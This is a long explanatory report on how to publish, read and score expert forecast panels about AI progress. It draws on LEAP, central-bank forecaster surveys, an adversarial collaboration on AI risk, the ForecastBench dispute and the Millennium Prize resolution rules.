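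Readers could also see why the two forecasters had changed their forecasts. Both had concluded that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought, with Kokotajlo putting the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. He now thought an Automated Coder would need to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take people one year rather than three.

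After Lifland and colleagues published their August update, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's website found it "very odd" to see separate sections with diverging forecasts, and asked whether the forecasters were failing to persuade each other. They may well have been, but that is useful to know, because a two-year difference between people who work together every day probably doesn't come from one of them having missed the other's arguments.

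Much of the disagreement disappeared in November, when Lifland and colleagues all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029, so the others must have moved further than he did.

Those six forecasts can't show how much people outside the group disagree. Eight days later, Mowshowitz (2026) responded in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He thinks it is a mistake to plan on having more time than that, and also a mistake to have no fallback in case it comes later. Someone who remembers only "2027" from the group's update will probably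 plan without that fallback.

Frontier Watch protects its respondents much more, by withholding individual scores and waiting for at least ten respondents before publishing. Caruso also lets respondents choose whether to be acknowledged. The index will change only when a wave is complete, so a dramatic week of news can't move it. Caruso calls reporting the spread a partial remedy for false precision.

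He doesn't specify which measure of spread he will use, and with ten people the choice affects their privacy. By the method used for the two invented panels, the ends of the interquartile range for ten answers are the third and eighth answers, so Frontier Watch would be publishing two people's scores without their names. If it gave the lowest and highest scores instead, readers might guess whose they were, since people with extreme views on AI often share them in public.

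The minimum of ten is therefore sensible, but reporting how many scores fall in each fifth of the scale would be better still. The counts would show whether respondents form two camps, which a median and an interquartile range can't do, and would reveal less about any one person. If a fifth contained only one score, Frontier Watch could merge it with a neighbouring fifth.

### What the central banks publish

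The Philadelphia Fed's survey began in 1968, and the ECB's in 1999. Both banks publish a main figure for readers in a hurry and put much of the disagreement further down. Their approach is a good starting point for a quarterly AI panel, although forecasts of next quarter's growth can be checked much sooner than forecasts of AGI.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) begins with the median forecasts of 32 people, including one that the American economy would grow at an annual rate of 2.5 percent that quarter. It gives the mean probability that growth will fall in each of 11 ranges. For inflation over the next ten years, it plots the median as a line and the interquartile range as a band, including results from past surveys.

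Its table on the natural rate of unemployment, the rate when the economy is in equilibrium, also lists the lowest and highest estimates. Among the forecasters who used the concept, the median was 4.1 per cent in both 2019 and 2020. But the estimates ran from 3.88 to 4.6 per cent in 2019 and from 3.5 to 6 per cent in 2020, after the pandemic had begun. The range had become more than three times as wide, which the median alone did not show. However, the lowest and highest answers can each come from one forecaster with an unusual view, so an interquartile range would have shown better how many forecasters had changed their estimates.

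Each of the ECB's forecasters gives a central forecast and probabilities for different outcomes. The bank can therefore chart disagreement, measured by how far the central forecasts differ, separately from the averaged probabilities, which mix disagreement with each forecaster's own uncertainty. In the July report, the average forecast for inflation in 2031 was 2 per cent, the same as the long-term forecast in the previous round. But the forecasters agreed more closely, because the share who answered exactly 2 per cent had risen from about 55 to about 65 per cent. For one question, about the effects of the war on inflation, one chart shows the mean, the median, the interquartile range and the outliers. The bank also provides the data behind its charts as a spreadsheet.

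The two surveys report figures that are easy to confuse. The ECB reported the share of its forecasters who expected the economy to shrink in at least one of the next four quarters, which rose from 7 to 15 per cent. The Philadelphia Fed reported the average probability its forecasters gave to the American economy shrinking in the third quarter, which fell from 25.1 to 13.3 per cent. On the agreeing panel, the average probability is 20 per cent, but the share who expect the event is zero because no expert thinks it more likely than not. An organiser who published only the share would hide the 20 per cent risk.

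The Philadelphia Fed thanks many of its forecasters by name and lets others stay anonymous, but doesn't match names to answers in its report. Both banks also release individual answers under code numbers. An AI panel with only ten members should check whether anyone could be identified from their answers before releasing them this way.

### Writing up the divided panel

For the agreeing panel, a single figure with the range is enough, as in "20 per cent, with all ten experts between 15 and 25". The divided panel's results need more care. Here is a one-figure version of them, using the model question about AI that can do the non-physical work of 20 occupations.

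> The panel's forecast is a 20 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2035, a business will be able to buy a single AI system that can do the non-physical work of all 20 occupations in Annex A. This is the median answer of ten experts, who answered separately. We chose the median as our headline figure before we asked them. Three judges will decide the outcome, as Annex B explains.

That paragraph is accurate and even includes the pooling rule, but the organiser of the agreeing panel could publish it unchanged. The next version could describe only the divided panel.

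> Our ten experts disagree about how likely it is that, by 31 December 2035, a business will be able to buy a single AI system that can do the non-physical work of all 20 occupations in Annex A. Five of the ten experts put the chance at 10 per cent or less, and four put it at 50 per cent or more. Their answers were 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 30, 50, 60, 80 and 90 per cent. The median, which we chose as our headline figure before we asked them, is 20 per cent, but nobody gave an answer between 10 and 30. The mean is 33 per cent. If you would prepare only for a chance above 25 per cent, five experts' answers are high enough and five are not, so we suggest reading their arguments in Annex C before relying on either average. Three judges will decide the outcome, as Annex B explains. If you have room to quote only one sentence, we ask that you use the second sentence of this paragraph.

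## Reading a published spread

The spread between LEAP's AGI dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute got each date by taking the median of the experts' answers.

Here is an invented panel of three that would produce the same dates.

| | 25 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 75 per cent chance by |
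|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who expects AGI very soon | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Expert who is very unsure | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Expert who expects AGI late in the century | 2080 | 2085 | 2090 |
| Median | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

Three experts who all gave the answers in the middle row would produce the same medians. Readers therefore can't tell from the published dates whether the panel agreed completely or its members' forecasts were more than half a century apart.

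A heading in the post announcing the result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the condition that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that condition an 80 per cent chance, so readers have to multiply each conditional probability by 0.8 to get the unconditional one.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
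|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. The 62.5 per cent is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. This is a rough estimate, since the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. By this estimate, 2050 is about seven years too early to quote as the panel's even-chance date.

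### Three ranges for the same forecast

LEAP reports three kinds of range for many of its questions about quantities. Murphy and colleagues give them for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 and the share of 2040 sales of newly approved American drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

| | Work hours, 2030 | Drug sales, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the experts' central forecasts | 18% | 25% |
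| Middle half of the experts' central forecasts | 9 to 30% | 10 to 50% |
| Typical expert's own range | 9 to 28% | 10 to 43% |
| Middle half of the pooled forecast | 7.3 to 34.6% | 8.4 to 53.8% |

The middle half of the central forecasts shows how much the experts disagree. The typical expert's own range shows how uncertain that expert is, and the AGI dates are the same kind of range. The pooled forecast combines disagreement and individual uncertainty. For work hours, the first two ranges are almost identical, so a reader who sees "9 to 30" without a label can't tell which it is.

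Across the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let experts express their uncertainty about a quantity, individual uncertainty accounted for 49 per cent of the variation and disagreement for 51 per cent. To calculate this, Murphy and colleagues started with each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts and fitted a smooth curve to them. They then mixed all the curves together and divided the variance of the mixture into two parts:

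variance of the pooled forecast = average of sᵢ² + average of (mᵢ − m)²

Here mᵢ is the mean of expert i's curve, sᵢ is its standard deviation, and m is the average of the means. The average of sᵢ² is individual uncertainty, and the average of (mᵢ − m)² is disagreement. This sum separates the two for quantities, as the corresponding sum does for yes-or-no questions.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10 per cent of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10. Individual uncertainty is the average of their variances, 25 and 100, which is 62.5. Each expert's mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20, so disagreement is 10 squared, or 100, which is 62 per cent of the total variance of 162.5.

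The experts gave no numbers below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the fitted formula determines how half of each expert's probability is distributed. Variance squares distances from the mean, which gives the tails a lot of influence, and Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable there. The split also varies by question, with disagreement making up 59 per cent of the variation for drug sales in 2027 but only 35 per cent for work hours in 2025. The overall figure is best read as "about half", and it doesn't cover the AGI dates, which LEAP collected later.

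If all the experts agreed on a central forecast but each stayed as unsure as before, 49 per cent of the pooled forecast's variance would remain. The forecast's standard deviation, the square root of the variance, would fall by only 30 per cent.

### Why experts disagree

Disagreement can have several causes, and each calls for a different response from the organiser.

| Cause | Sign in the answers | Way to check |
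|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the question | Experts' reasons describe different events | Ask everyone to judge the same borderline cases |
| Different evidence | One expert relies on a fact that the others don't mention | Show everyone the fact and ask again |
| Different models of how the world works | Experts use the same fact to support opposite conclusions | Ask what each would forecast if a particular event happened |
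| Different values | Experts expect the same events but disagree about whether they are bad | Replace words like "catastrophe" with a description of the event |
| Carelessness | An expert's answers contradict one another | Point out the contradiction and ask again |

Carelessness is the easiest to detect if the organiser asks overlapping questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for a range for economic growth, a second range if AI progressed rapidly, and the probability that it would. These three answers imply a range for slower progress. Some economists gave such a narrow overall range that the implied variance for slower progress was negative, which is impossible. Depending on the question, 11 to 21 per cent of economists' answers failed this test. The rate was generally higher among the public and lower among superforecasters.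 Some failures may come from the curves fitted to the answers rather than from the answers themselves.

LEAP's written reasons include a clear example of experts using different models. One expert thought that progress in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress in the next five years. Another thought that progress over the last three years had been immense, so highly autonomous systems could well arrive in the next five. A better summary of recent progress would probably not change either forecast much.

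This may be the usual situation in debates about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. About 40 per cent of these were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and 11 per cent about values, although current facts made up 39 per cent of the premises in the arguments.

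One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and Yampolskiy answers that people would have no second chance after extinction.

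Values mattered more in some other arguments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree partly about whether the gains will spread by themselves, which evidence could help settle. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms. A panel could agree on the number of jobs lost and still disagree about whether urgent action is needed.

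People arguing on a podcast may leave out their real reasons, and they aren't giving probabilities. Koçak and colleagues tried to deal with the missing reasons by having the language models fill in unstated premises, but as a result the models supplied more than 40 per cent of the value judgements in the data. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. The results are good evidence that public arguments about AI risk seldom depend on current facts, but weaker evidence about why panel members' forecasts differ.

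*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field by the research organisation RAND, sorts disagreements about timelines by three questions: whether bigger versions of today's systems will be enough for AGI, how fast AGI would change the economy, and how quickly AI would improve after matching people. According to the review, language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The review is a useful overview of the arguments, but a particular expert's position is better quoted from the original source.

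The review suggests what might settle each question. To find out whether bigger systems will be enough, it recommends watching whether training runs that cost at least $10 billion produce models that can handle unfamiliar tasks. It is less hopeful about settling how fast the economy will change. More years of data showing little effect on productivity would not settle the argument, because one economist could conclude that AI is spreading slowly, while another could reply that electricity took decades to raise productivity, so a delay is what we should expect from an important technology.

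### Disagreeing about AI or about its effects

Experts' economic forecasts depend on how fast they think AI will improve and what effect they think it will have. Suppose three economists forecast annual growth, and each expects 2 per cent if AI progress isn't rapid.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist who expects rapid progress and moderate effects | 40% | 5% | 3.2% |
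| Economist who doubts both | 10% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Economist who doubts rapid progress but expects huge effects | 10% | 14% | 3.2% |

The two experts who forecast 3.2 per cent agree on little else. If AI progress turned out to be rapid, one would raise the forecast to 5 per cent and the other to 14 per cent.

Karger and colleagues asked about AI progress and its economic effects separately, so they could estimate which contributed more to the disagreement. The economists did disagree about AI progress, and the middle half of their probabilities for rapid progress by 2030 ran from 6.7 to 20 per cent. But most of their disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that the dispute was "about the AI, not about the economics".

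The method probably exaggerates the role of economics. It treats slow and moderate AI progress as one scenario, although the middle half of economists' probabilities for slow progress ran from 16.8 to 60 per cent. It will therefore count some of that disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about AI's effects. The scenarios also describe AI in 2030, while many of the forecasts are for 2050, so the method also counts any disagreement about progress between those years as disagreement about effects. These problems may not reverse the result, but they make it less decisive.

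### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

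The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The worried experts' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but the sceptics' arguments were not the only reason. Of the six worried experts who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The gap seems unlikely to be due to misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics also did not seem to care less about the danger, since several of them thought that even a 1 per cent risk was alarmingly high.

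The participants also looked for questions that would close within seven years, by 2030, and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was about what METR, then called ARC Evals, would find when it tested whether AI systems could operate on their own. The Institute calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, leaving about 95 per cent of the disagreement.

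The sceptics and the worried experts were much closer on a broader question, which asked how likely AI was to have severe negative effects, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the worried experts gave 40 per cent. This question changed both the period and the kinds of harm, so it isn't clear which narrowed the gap. But the answers suggest that much of the original disagreement was about how soon AI could cause harm and how extreme that harm could be.

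The rest of the gap seems to come from general views about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would test either view. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

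The Institute chose these people because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the worried experts. The result shows how persistent a wide gap can be, but most panels will contain many people whose views fall in between. Koçak and colleagues cite the exercise as support for their finding that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and forecasts. The finding is more convincing because two such different methods led to similar conclusions.

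### When agreement is misleading

A panel's narrow spread could come from good evidence or from shared mistakes. Averaging the answers does little to correct shared mistakes.

Suppose ten experts forecast a year, and each is typically wrong by ten years. Write ρ for the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then:

typical spread of the answers = 10 × √(1 − ρ)

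typical error of their average = 10 × √(0.1 + 0.9ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Spread of the answers (standard deviation) | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.6 | 6.3 years | 8.0 years |
| 0.9 | 3.2 years | 9.5 years |

In this example, the panel whose answers are closest together has the least accurate average.

*Prompting for Policy* (2025) gives an extreme example of a panel agreeing closely without being more accurate. It compares human economic forecasters with a panel of AI personas, made by having a language model play different forecasters. The personas' interquartile ranges were mostly below 0.001 percentage points, while the human forecasters' ranges started at about 0.17 points and were often wider. Yet the two panels were about equally accurate. Their average errors were identical in seven of the 16 comparisons for the period covered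 by the model's training data, and their accuracy was broadly similar for later periods, which the model couldn't have memorised.

Forecasters can also agree for incompatible reasons. In LEAP's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people whose forecasts pointed in the same direction disagreed deeply in their written reasons. Some thought high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring in much more revenue without companies having to hire more people. Someone who reads only the numbers will be surprised when news moves these forecasters in opposite directions.

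A reader can judge how much weight to give the experts' agreement by looking at the answers they gave before seeing one another's and checking whether their reasons cite different evidence. If the organiser has published neither those answers nor the reasons, a narrow spread shouldn't add much confidence.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Even when experts don't copy each other, the spread of their forecasts is a poor measure of how uncertain they are. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' forecasts were fairly close together when the question made no assumption about AI, but the range of plausible outcomes widened when it assumed rapid progress. The economists appeared to agree partly because they all thought rapid progress was unlikely.

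The research team also estimated how much of the variation in each forecast came from forecasters' own uncertainty and how much from disagreement among them. The table shows the results for economists and AI experts combined, converted to standard deviations in percentage points.

| Forecast | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth in 2030 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Economic growth in 2050 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
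| Share of adults in the labour force in 2030 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

For growth in 2030, individual uncertainty is more than twice as large as disagreement, so a reader who looks only at the distance between central forecasts would think the experts much surer than they are. There is no simple correction, because the ratio of uncertainty to disagreement changes. Between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts for the labour force, disagreement more than triples, while individual uncertainty grows by less than a third.

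### How readers react to experts who disagree

Readers seem to prefer experts who agree on a vague forecast to experts whose precise forecasts conflict. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students pairs of forecasts of sea-level rise over 50 years at ports in southern California. Every pair covered the same range, 10 to 40 inches.

| | Forecasts | Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | Average range readers gave |
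|---|---|---|---|
| Vague experts who agree | Both say 10 to 40 inches | 4.3 | 23 inches |
| Precise experts who disagree | One says 10 inches, the other 40 | 3.8 | 22 inches |
| Vague experts who disagree | One says 10 to 25 inches, the other 25 to 40 | 4.0 | 20 inches |

The students' best guesses hardly differed, at 25 or 26 inches each time. But they were most confident when the experts agreed on a vague range. When two precise experts disagreed, the students were least confident and offered the most for insurance against being wrong. When they compared the pairs of experts afterwards, they rated the pair that agreed on a vague range as the most credible and most likely to be accurate.

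An online study with 937 usable responses found the same pattern, although the difference in confidence was smaller. It also tested 30 combinations of vague forecasts. When two experts' ranges overlapped, people reacted almost as if the experts agreed. When the ranges only touched or were separated by a gap, people reacted more as they did to contradictory precise forecasts.

In both studies, people's own ranges were on average much narrower than the 30 inches the experts' forecasts covered. Readers of LEAP's AGI dates may also narrow the range, remembering 2039 to 2065 as "around 2050".

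Showing a range doesn't necessarily damage trust. Benjamin and Budescu cite earlier work in which people judged moderately vague financial forecasts more credible and accurate than precise ones. People seem to expect a degree of precision that suits the subject, and a single date for AGI may strike them as too exact. Showing that experts disagree is riskier. In other research Benjamin and Budescu cite, people who knew less about a subject, or were less comfortable with numbers, were more likely to attribute experts' disagreement to incompetence, while those who knew more tended to suspect bias.

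This gives the organiser of the divided panel an awkward incentive to publish only the range. Readers would probably trust "Our experts put the chance at 3 to 60 per cent" more than a list showing that five experts said 10 per cent or less and four said 50 or more, but they would be misreading the range as a vague answer that all ten experts agreed on. The organiser should show the disagreement and explain what causes it, so that readers have a better explanation than incompetence. These experiments involved two experts and sea level, so nobody knows how large the effect would be for a panel on AI.

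### The dispute over ForecastBench

Readers usually see a summary of a panel's results rather than the full report. In February 2026 a dispute broke out over how much one of LEAP's summaries had left out.

For the fifth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark the Institute runs. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post on 23 February, the Institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on progress in automated forecasting.

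Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI can replace them. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the word because the blog post left out an important passage from the full report. In that passage, the Institute explained that many forecasters expected AI to do well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but to struggle with geopolitics. Others thought the benchmark's design favoured AI.

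Superforecasters were among those who made the second point most explicitly. The human scores came from a single round in 2024, and AI systems were now answering different questions, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Institute also tested several AI systems every two weeks, and one respondent pointed out that, with enough attempts, a system would pass by luck. According to Good Judgment, many of those who gave early dates also argued that beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much.

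The Institute's summary was more careful than the complaint suggests. In the sentence introducing the result, which Good Judgment quotes, the Institute wrote that the significance of beating superforecasters "is debated". Its dates were accurate, and "bullish" is a fair description of a group that expects AI to pass a test sooner than others do. Not all the superforecasters thought the test was easy, and one wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

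Good Judgment was right, though, that the summary left out why the result was debated. Someone who read only the blog post could reasonably conclude that superforecasters expected AI to become better than them at forecasting by 2028, when many of them may have expected only that it would beat an old score on a test they didn't fully trust.

Good Judgment also pointed out that superforecasters still had a large lead on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one AI system had passed the superforecasters' median on those questions, and that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark as a whole. This time the Institute put the main caveats in the post itself: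 it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, the comparison became less reliable with time, and the results fitted parity better than a clear AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Neither the February summary nor the complaint reports how many people who gave early dates thought the benchmark was a poor test. The Institute could have found out with one more question, such as how likely an AI system that beat the benchmark would be to beat a new group of superforecasters on new questions.

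## Checking the panel against events and keeping its series comparable

If a panel gives AI a 20 per cent chance of crossing a threshold and AI crosses it, the panel wasn't necessarily wrong, because one in five events with that probability should happen. An organiser can judge a panel only over many resolved questions, using more than one measure.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a panel gives a 20 per cent chance to each of ten events, and two of them happen. The Brier penalty is 0.64 for each event that happened and 0.04 for each that didn't, so the average is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10, or 0.16. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who gave 90 per cent to the two that happened and 5 per cent to the rest would have scored 0.004.

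The panel in this example is perfectly calibrated, which means that events happen as often as its probabilities imply. But it could not tell which two events would happen, so it scores much worse than the forecaster who could. To check calibration, the organiser groups forecasts with similar probabilities and counts how many of the events in each group happened. Ten questions are too few for this check, because even a perfectly calibrated panel will see four or more of ten unrelated 20 per cent events happen about one time in eight.

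For forecasts of a quantity, the organiser can also check coverage, which is how often the result falls inside the published range. The range between an expert's 25th and 75th percentiles should contain the result half the time. With 20 unrelated questions, anything from 6 to 14 results inside that range would be unsurprising.

The interquartile range across experts has no such target. Ten experts may all give central forecasts between 18 and 22 while each is unsure by 15 points either way. Most results will then fall outside that range, although no expert has made a mistake. The organiser should test each expert's own range or the pooled forecast instead. Coverage doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, because the event either happens or doesn't, and neither result can fall inside a range such as 3 to 60 per cent.

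Experts can also cheat a coverage test by giving an enormous range for half of the questions and a tiny one for the rest. Murphy and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each percentile separately. For a forecast of percentile q, written as a fraction, the penalty is:

q × (result − forecast), if the result is higher than the forecast

(1 − q) × (forecast − result), if the result is lower

Suppose an expert expects AI to assist 18 per cent of work hours, with a range from 9 to 28. If the result is 40, the three penalties are 0.25 × 31, 0.5 × 22 and 0.75 × 12, which add up to 27.75. An expert with the same first two answers but an upper value of 45 would have a total penalty of 20. If the result is 20, the expert with the narrower range has the lower penalty, 5.75 against 10. Experts therefore do best by giving the range they believe. Murphy and colleagues warn that big prizes for the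 top scorers can undo this incentive, because a forecaster who needs to finish first has a reason to exaggerate.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000, and only one had an accepted solution when LEAP asked. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts.

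| By the end of | Median | Middle half of experts | Top tenth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3 to 20% | 44.5% or more |
| 2030 | 20% | 10 to 50% | 65% or more |
| 2040 | 60% | 30 to 81% | 95% or more |

AI solved one within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof came with a written paper and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

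A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof working with the company's model Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

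Under the rules in Murphy and colleagues' paper, a correct proof is not enough to settle LEAP's question, though most people would say the question now has its answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report either that AI has found a solution or that people who found one testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If the institute makes no credible report by the deadline, the answer is no.

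Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The institute decides at its "sole discretion" whether a solution has been accepted. Even if a qualifying outlet had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the two years wouldn't end until September 2028.

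General acceptance may take longer for the Riemann hypothesis because nobody has a proof that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the announcement of a formally verified proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't resolve the question yet, because the institute hasn't said in its own voice that anyone has solved either problem. The update also says that the path to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and it defends the unhurried pace of evaluation. On this reading, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. LEAP's rules don't mention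 the prize itself, though, so somebody could argue that the update is already a credible report that a solution exists.

That would give some odd scores.

| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Penalty if the answer is no | Penalty if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| 10% (median expert) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 44.5% (edge of the top tenth) | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The experts who best foresaw what AI would do in mathematics would get the worst scores. The answer for 2030 is less certain. The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after the proof's publication. The same delay would put the next award in 2033 or later.

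Some panelists had anticipated this. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2 per cent for 2027, 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he put 2027 close to zero because of the two-year rule. His 2 per cent was a good forecast of what the Clay Mathematics Institute would do, but it gave readers almost no information about AI.

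Other low answers came from doubts about AI. One expert thought current systems couldn't do this kind of creative mathematics. Another cited the institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Readers who saw the median, or even the full list of answers, couldn't tell which low answers came from these doubts and which came from a careful reading of the prize rules. Mayland warned that if a question isn't well defined, 100 people may each forecast a different question.

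### What the median and the spread prepared readers for

The median forecast was a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems in the five years to 2030. A mathematics department planning its hiring might well have ignored that figure if it had seen nothing else. If it had also been told that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50 per cent or more, it would have had good reason to ask what those experts knew.

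Many panelists with high forecasts cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, perhaps within a year and a half. A rival company solved it about two months after that. Mayland called the remark the biggest influence on his forecast and was surprised that the other panelists hadn't given it more weight.

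The spread was much less helpful for 2027. Three quarters of the experts gave 20 per cent or less, and AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. A reader who trusted the middle half of the answers would have been almost as surprised as one who trusted the median. Only the top tenth of experts treated the event as a serious possibility by then.

LEAP could have avoided the confusion between mathematics and procedure by asking separately whether AI will produce a proof that independent experts or proof checkers confirm within three months, and whether the Clay Mathematics Institute will recognise it by the deadline. It is too late to ask the first question about 2027, but the Forecasting Research Institute can still publish how it interprets the existing rule, and should do so before anyone's prize depends on it.

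### The wider record

The largest set of scored forecasts about existential risk comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued for months and few changed their minds. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including AI, bioweapons and renewable energy.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

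The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, which is a strong argument for pooling. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and it didn't beat an extrapolation of the trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, so it was easy to score well by using these formulas or giving low probabilities.

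On AI, the two groups weren't equal, and both were too low.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
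| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An organiser who knew only that the groups were equally accurate overall might have weighted them equally on AI. But there are only four questions here, and better language models explain the results of all of them, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

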